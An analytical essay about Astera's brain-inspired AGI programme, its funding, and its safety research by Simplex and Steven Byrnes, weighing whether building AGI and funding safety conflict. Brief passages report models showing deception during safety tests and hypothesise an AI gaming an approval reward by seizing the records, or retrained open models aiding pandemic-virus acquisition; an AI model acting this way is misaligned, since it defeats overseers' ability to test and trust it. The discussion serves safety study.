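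The idea works, at least in simulation. Zhang, Terver and Rabbat (2026), in *H-JEPA*, raised success in a difficult maze from 18% to 73% by using three levels, with less computation. But planning inside a learned model has a persistent weakness, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls "hallucinated planning". A planner searches for plans that the model predicts will go well, so it tends to find the model's mistakes. Errors in the world model also held back Obelisk's zombie-dodging agent.

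There is no known paper or software release from George's team since February 2026, though a small one could easily have been missed. The team's page listed none in July. By then Astera had added to the page's list of Obelisk's original three questions, with new questions about hierarchical world models, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lessons from the structure of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

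Ten months is not long for a group that was still hiring. George told Forbes that he hoped to reach 30 researchers in 2026, though he could not match the salaries at OpenAI and the big technology companies. Given Astera's rules on early release, the group's silence probably means that the work is at an early stage. Outsiders therefore have to judge the programme by George and Lázaro-Gredilla's work elsewhere.

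### What transformers were supposed to lack

McCaleb and George doubt that bigger transformers will lead to AGI. McCaleb told Forbes that transformers are "probably just doing one aspect", prediction, and that planning, decision-making and motivation are missing. When he announced George's appointment, he wrote that current AI cannot plan over long sequences of actions or learn continuously as people do, and that it needs massive datasets where people need a handful of examples. Some of these claims have held up much better than others.

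The point about **long-range planning** looks out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the ARC Prize, which runs tests of general intelligence, tried it on ARC-AGI-3. The test puts an AI system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the goal and the rules and then plan. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests.

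The gap between those scores suggests that McCaleb was right to think memory matters for planning, but changing the software around the model was enough to close the gap. Obelisk had proposed to measure progress on problems where people do much better than AI. ARC-AGI-3 is close to that kind of problem, though such problems are getting harder to find.

**Learning from few examples.** The answer depends on what counts as an example. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model on altered versions of a standard robot test, which involved moving a bowl to a plate from various starting places. Astra learned from material in its prompt, without retraining, and succeeded in all 200 trials. A specialised robot model, π0.5, scored only 1% on the versions with changed tasks and 20% on those with swapped positions.

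A leading model can pick up a new task without a massive dataset for that task, but only because its original training used far more data than any person sees. McCaleb's criticism still applies to the total resources that learning requires. Astera points out that the brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and efficiency now looks like a better argument for brain-inspired AI than any ability current models lack.

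McCaleb's strongest claim is about **continual learning**. Researchers can make a model improve with experience, but usually by giving it notes. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), for instance, Astra controls a robot using a working memory that carries over between attempts, along with the scores of earlier attempts. The lessons stay in that memory, and the network itself does not change.

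It is unclear whether this matters. A person can do a lot with a good notebook, but some skills are hard to write down, and notes become harder to use as they accumulate. If notes turn out to be enough, the most distinctive scientific reason for Astera's programme largely disappears.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Forbes in January 2026 that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and not a single sweeping one. He thus accepted that something was still missing, but disagreed with McCaleb and George about whether researchers needed to start again or could add the missing parts to existing systems. So far, developments in 2026 have supported Altman's view, since preserved reasoning and external memory are both additions of this kind.

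By September OpenAI was saying Astra marked the start of the "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived, but AGI Society notes that he gave no definition or test.

### Paying for the neglected approach

In his announcement, McCaleb accepts that transformers will probably keep producing remarkable results, but argues that good alternatives go unexplored when nearly everyone works on one approach. This is a reasonable way to think about philanthropy, because another $1 billion would make little difference to the companies building transformers but could pay for much of a small field. Even a 5% chance of finding something important that everyone else had missed might be worth the money.

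*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), based on a National Science Foundation workshop held in August 2025, offers outside support for the view that this field needs work. It found that neuroscience and AI were still only loosely connected, and identified three fundamental gaps in what AI could do. However, the workshop took place a year before Astra, and people who work between the two fields have an interest in seeing them funded.

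Brain-inspired AI may be less neglected than it was. In June 2026 Flourish, a start-up that studies real neurons to build AI that uses much less power, raised $500 million from Jeff Bezos and others, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). That is about five years of Astera's AGI commitment. AMI, the laboratory of the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, raised $1 billion to work on world models, which are also central to Lázaro-Gredilla's research. Astera can be more patient than these companies. George says start-ups have to worry about "the next fundraise and the next demo", and a ten-year commitment removes that pressure.

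Ten years could also be too long. If the leading laboratories build AGI well before then, another way of building it will be worth much less, unless it produces cheaper or, as McCaleb also hopes, safer AI. Tsao's neuroscience is less exposed to this risk, because better treatments for blindness or depression would be valuable whoever builds AGI first. Astera is also probably right that the work is too large for most university laboratories and too far from a product for most companies. On the evidence so far, the $600 million is easier to justify than the $1 billion.

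## Paying for AGI research and AI safety at the same time

Astera's AGI programme may fail or produce results too late, but it could also be dangerous if it succeeds. McCaleb and Astera both believe that advanced AI could do enormous harm and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe, yet Astera is paying for a new way to build it.

### What McCaleb has said about AI

McCaleb has said fairly little in public about the dangers of AI. In his early post for MIRI, he wrote that human-level AI could turn out very well or very badly. By September 2023, when he explained the Imbue investment to Konrad and Cai, he sounded more like a competitor. He said other laboratories "were making a lot of progress", so it seemed like the time to buy the chips and "go for it".

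Astera's old page on AGI, which was online by May 2025, called for AGI "that doesn't destroy the things humans care about". The pledge letter that Chou and McCaleb signed that year does not mention AI. In *An innovator's journey*, an undated podcast interview from the Stellar Development Foundation, McCaleb discussed AI as "the last science project", presumably because a capable enough AI would do the rest of science itself.

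In February 2026 McCaleb and Chou wrote that AI was taking civilization "toward an event horizon", the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns. Two days later, in his clearest account of the safety problem, McCaleb said that nobody knows how to build systems whose goals stay in line with human values in situations their training did not cover, and that nobody can reliably tell why today's models decide as they do. He expected brain-inspired AI to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive".

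In March McCaleb told Forbes that AI would be "the most transformative thing that humans ever create", according to QOSHE's repost. He said people would have a better chance of understanding AI if it worked more like a brain, whereas current systems risk becoming "very alien".

That month, on its page for the division he runs, Astera warned of "a real risk" that AI could destroy what humans care about. It added that even if things go well, people will have to change to remain relevant over the next few decades. The division aims to help them do so, which helps explain why an AI laboratory would want to write information into brains.

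McCaleb does not discuss human extinction, regulation or slowing AI development in any of these statements. He may have done so elsewhere, such as on social media, but his views on them are not part of his case for Astera.

### The argument against doing both

The conflict between Astera's two aims is easiest to see as an argument:

1. AGI could cause catastrophic harm.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make it safe.
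3. A new route to AGI makes it more likely that somebody will build it before anyone solves that problem.
4. So paying for a new route adds danger, even if the same funder also pays for safety research.

Astera accepts the first two steps. It responds to the third on its *AI Safety* page, arguing that some routes to AGI are probably safer than others, and that finding out how risky a brain-like route is could shift AI development in a safer direction.

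This is a reasonable defence of early research. An agent in a toy maze cannot hurt anybody, and studying it may reveal something about how its successors would behave. The defence weakens as the systems improve, because the most informative experiments on the dangers of a powerful system involve building something close to one. If brain-like AI then turned out to be the more dangerous kind, Astera would have to stop and persuade everyone else to stop too. Astera does not say on its safety page what finding would make it stop.

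How much danger the programme adds also depends on whether it works. If George's team finds nothing that transformers lack, it will have done little harm or good. If the team builds intelligence that runs on about as much power as a light bulb, many more people could afford to run it, which would make it harder to control.

### Simplex and what a network believes

The largest safety effort at Astera is Simplex, which Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded to study how neural networks represent the world. Shai used to train rats and record their brain activity. Riechers, a theoretical physicist, studied the limits of prediction and turned down a tenure-track job to work on AI. An August 2025 interview for Astera, *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), still described Simplex as a grantee. By March 2026, Simplex led safety research within Neuro-AI and was hiring people as Astera employees,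 according to its job advertisement *Senior Research Scientist* (Simplex, 2026).

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. Simplex argues that to do this well, a network must keep track of the probabilities of the hidden states that the source of the text might be in.

Imagine a machine with two settings that you cannot see. On setting 1 it prints A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and on setting 2 it does the reverse. After each letter it has a 10% chance of switching. You start with no idea which setting it is on, so you give each a probability of 0.5. Then it prints an A. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives:

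P(setting 1 | A) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The machine may have switched since then, so your probability that it is now on setting 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The chance that the next letter is another A is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 64%.

If it prints a B instead, the same two steps lower your probability of setting 1 to about 0.43. If the letters had been B and then A, you would have ended at 0.57. Because the order matters, a good predictor can't just count letters and has to update its beliefs at each step.

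Your belief is a point on a line between 0 and 1 if there are two settings, and a point in a triangle if there are three, with each corner representing certainty about one setting. If you plot the beliefs that every possible sequence of letters produces, you can get a fractal of triangles within triangles.

Shai and Riechers calculated this pattern in advance for a simple artificial process, then trained a transformer to predict the process's output. Although the training data didn't include the hidden states, they found the predicted fractal in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes input. An early funding proposal from Simplex describes how the layers build the fractal. The first step places three points in a triangle, the attention layer turns each point into a smaller triangle, and the next layer stretches the result towards its final shape.

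Simplex found that transformers represent more than they need to predict the next letter. Two different beliefs sometimes give the same odds for the next letter and only lead to different predictions later on. Transformers keep such beliefs apart in their earlier layers and lose the distinction only in the last ones. This is a reply to the objection that any good predictor must contain information about these beliefs in some form. Teams at a hackathon also found the pattern in recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time. This matters for Astera because its AGI team is looking for alternatives to transformers.

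Most of Simplex's later work extends the theory to more complicated sources. When training data comes from several sources, for example, a network has to infer both which source produced its input and what state that source is in. Simplex argues that this helps explain how language models learn from examples in a prompt.

The newest result is about worlds with many parts. Ten switches that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A complete set of beliefs about them takes 1,023 probabilities, because all 1,024 must add up to 1 and the last can be worked out from the others. If the switches are independent, ten probabilities are enough, one for each switch. An eleventh independent switch would double the number of combinations but require only one more probability.

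Simplex reports that transformers naturally split their beliefs into parts in this way. This suggests that researchers could inspect or change one part without disturbing the others, which would be very useful for safety. But parts of the real world affect each other much more than ten separate switches do, and it is unclear how neatly a large language model could separate them.

In the original experiment, the researchers knew what to look for because they had designed the hidden process. Nobody has a full description of the process behind all human writing. In March 2026, Simplex still listed finding these patterns in real language models, without knowing in advance what to look for, as one of its goals, though by July Astera said the group was scaling its approach up to the most advanced systems. The theory also best fits models that predict perfectly, which real models don't.

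Even so, this is some of the most convincing work Astera has paid for, because the theory led to a surprising prediction that was correct. The work is also useful for the AI systems people already use. Riechers told Mahalingam that models increasingly show signs of deception, especially during safety tests. A tool that could read a model's beliefs might reveal, for example, that the model had detected it was being tested.

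The hardest part of AI safety is about goals, and Simplex's main results, which are about beliefs, might not reveal what a model is trying to achieve. For example, two chess players can agree completely about the position on the board while each tries to beat the other.

### Byrnes and what a brain wants

Steven Byrnes, who has worked for Astera since about 2022, studies goals more directly. He asks how people could safely use an AGI that learned and thought like a brain, and considers this an unsolved technical problem.

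Byrnes separates the parts of the brain that learn, such as the cortex, from the parts that steer, such as the hypothalamus. The learning parts gain knowledge and skills over a lifetime. The steering parts supply innate drives, like hunger and the wish for company, which influence what the learning parts come to want. In place of those drives, a brain-like AGI would have a reward function, a rule that scores what happens to it. According to a forum summary of Byrnes's revised series, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the design of that function is critical to making such an AGI safe.

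Engineers can easily train an AI to do the wrong thing. If they reward it whenever people say they are pleased with it, the AI might learn to earn that reward by helping people or by taking over whatever records their answers.

*What is Obelisk's research agenda?*, an outside description of the laboratory that draws heavily on Byrnes's ideas, sets out two routes to a safe system:

- **Controlled AGI** would have automatic checks on its thoughts, and would be cautious about applying its values to unfamiliar situations.
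- **Social-instinct AGI** would feel something like an idealised love for humanity. To build it, researchers would first have to work out how the equivalent drives operate in people.

The first route needs a reliable way to read an AI's thoughts, and Simplex could help with that. The second needs a kind of neuroscience that barely exists. The introduction to Brain Inspired's interview with Byrnes, *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, describes the aim as understanding human motives well enough to avoid building "AGI sociopaths". A sociopath illustrates the problem because someone can have a working human cortex and still not care about other people.

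This is a serious problem for McCaleb's claim that brain-inspired AI would be more naturally aligned with people. If Byrnes is right, copying how people think and perceive does not copy what they want. The research problems on Astera's Neuro-AI page are almost all about the learning half of the brain. One is about how an agent connects rewards with the actions that earned them, but none is about what the rewards should be. The list is not exhaustive, but a team could solve every problem on it and have a very capable AI without a good answer to the question Byrnes considers critical.

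Solving some of those problems could make an AI more dangerous. *Position Paper* (2025), on the limits of alignment, argues that autonomy, self-motivation and lifelong learning inevitably give an AGI the capacity for harmful behaviour. McCaleb counts motivation among the things transformers lack. Continual learning also complicates safety testing, because a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when it passed the test.

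The same paper compares hoping for a universally trustworthy AGI to hoping for a universally trustworthy human. This is also a problem for the social-instinct approach, since people with normal social instincts still start wars.

Astera deserves some credit for paying Byrnes to make a case that is uncomfortable for its own AGI programme. He appeared on a 2025 podcast titled *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*. If somebody is going to build brain-like AGI anyway, it is much better to have people working on its dangers beforehand. But that argument supports funding Byrnes more than funding George, and it depends on brain-like AGI arriving early enough to matter. In his revised series, Byrnes argues that today's language models are not AGI and still have large gaps in independent long-term planning, a position that is harder to defend after GPT-6 Astra's results.

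### Would people understand it better?

McCaleb's other safety claim, that people could understand a brain-like system more easily, is plausible for some of George's designs. In a clone-structured graph, a researcher can see the agent's estimate of which copy of the white room it is in. But this is because George gave the model an explicit structure, which engineers could do without studying the brain. Brains themselves are very hard to interpret. Shai, who has studied both, told Mahalingam that research into the workings of AI systems has in many ways overtaken neuroscience, partly because in an artificial network "you can look at everything".

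Neuroscience could still make AI safer in more limited ways. The Transmitter gives the example of image recognisers that mistake a dog for a microwave when a little noise is added to the picture. Larger models and more data have not solved this problem, which also affects language models. The brain is much more resilient, and if Tsao's division found out why, engineers could try to build the same resilience into existing systems without needing a new route to AGI.

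Understanding a system is also different from controlling it. Simplex's slogan is "understanding is safety", but Michael Nielsen, a physicist and research fellow at Astera, argued almost the opposite in a talk there in January 2026. In the published version, *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), he says that any deep enough understanding of the world is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons.

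Nielsen is sceptical even of research on making AI systems do what their users intend. He argues that customers want such systems, so the research helps companies sell AI and speeds up its development, and that others can remove the safeguards later. He compares this research to trying to make matches safe. Society deals with fire mainly by protecting everything else, with building codes, better materials and alarms, and by 2014 these protections were costing the United States more than $300 billion a year.

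The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a match, unlike an AI system, cannot make plans. Nielsen accepts that people still need to prevent AI systems from going rogue, so his argument is mostly a reason to spend more on society's defences, and only partly a reason to spend less on work like Simplex's. The argument counts more strongly against the AGI programme, whose researchers aim to understand intelligence deeply and publish what they learn. Nielsen attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined further involvement. He told his audience at Astera that he wondered what a healthy approach to superintelligence would look like, and hoped they could contribute to one.

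### Who decides what to publish

Astera has made two promises about publication that could easily conflict. It says on its openness page that it releases everything it funds, including models, but on its safety page it says that it weighs the possible harms before releasing code or results. McCaleb leans towards openness, and wrote in February 2026 that distributed work across the field would serve progress on AGI better than "locking insights away".

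The Open Science Policy does not settle which promise comes first. For sensitive data, Astera tells researchers to ask Prachee Avasthi, its head of open science. The policy has no rule for AI. It does not define a dangerous capability, require a test before release or give anyone from the safety team a say. Astera may have an internal procedure, but outsiders cannot check it. It would also be better if the final decision did not rest with the person whose job is to promote openness.

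Astera also tells prospective AI researchers that they need not publish results, which is inconsistent with its general rules on early release. This freedom would let the team keep a dangerous discovery secret, but also any other result.

These gaps matter little while the team is working on mazes, but they would matter a great deal if it built a powerful model, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Nielsen cites a group that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. The team would find it easiest to agree on a written rule before it has an exciting result to publish.

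### How much goes to safety

Astera has committed an average of at least $100 million a year to AGI. Its safety page lists no budget, so its funding for AGI and safety cannot be compared directly.

Simplex's size gives a rough idea of its costs. At the time of its early funding proposal, Simplex was just its two founders, who wanted to hire four people for a year. Its first money came from other AI safety funders. By March 2026 it had a second team in London but still called itself small. If each researcher costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million (a tenth of the AGI average) would pay for 33 researchers. Simplex's staff costs are probably well below $10 million, though its computing could be expensive.

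A low ratio would not prove that Astera neglects safety. Training AI systems costs more than studying small ones, and some of George's work could make AI easier to understand. But if most of the money went to making AI more capable, the programme would be hard to describe as mainly a safety effort. McCaleb's giving outside Astera would not change the balance much. All the donations MIRI lists from him would pay for less than three days of the AGI programme.
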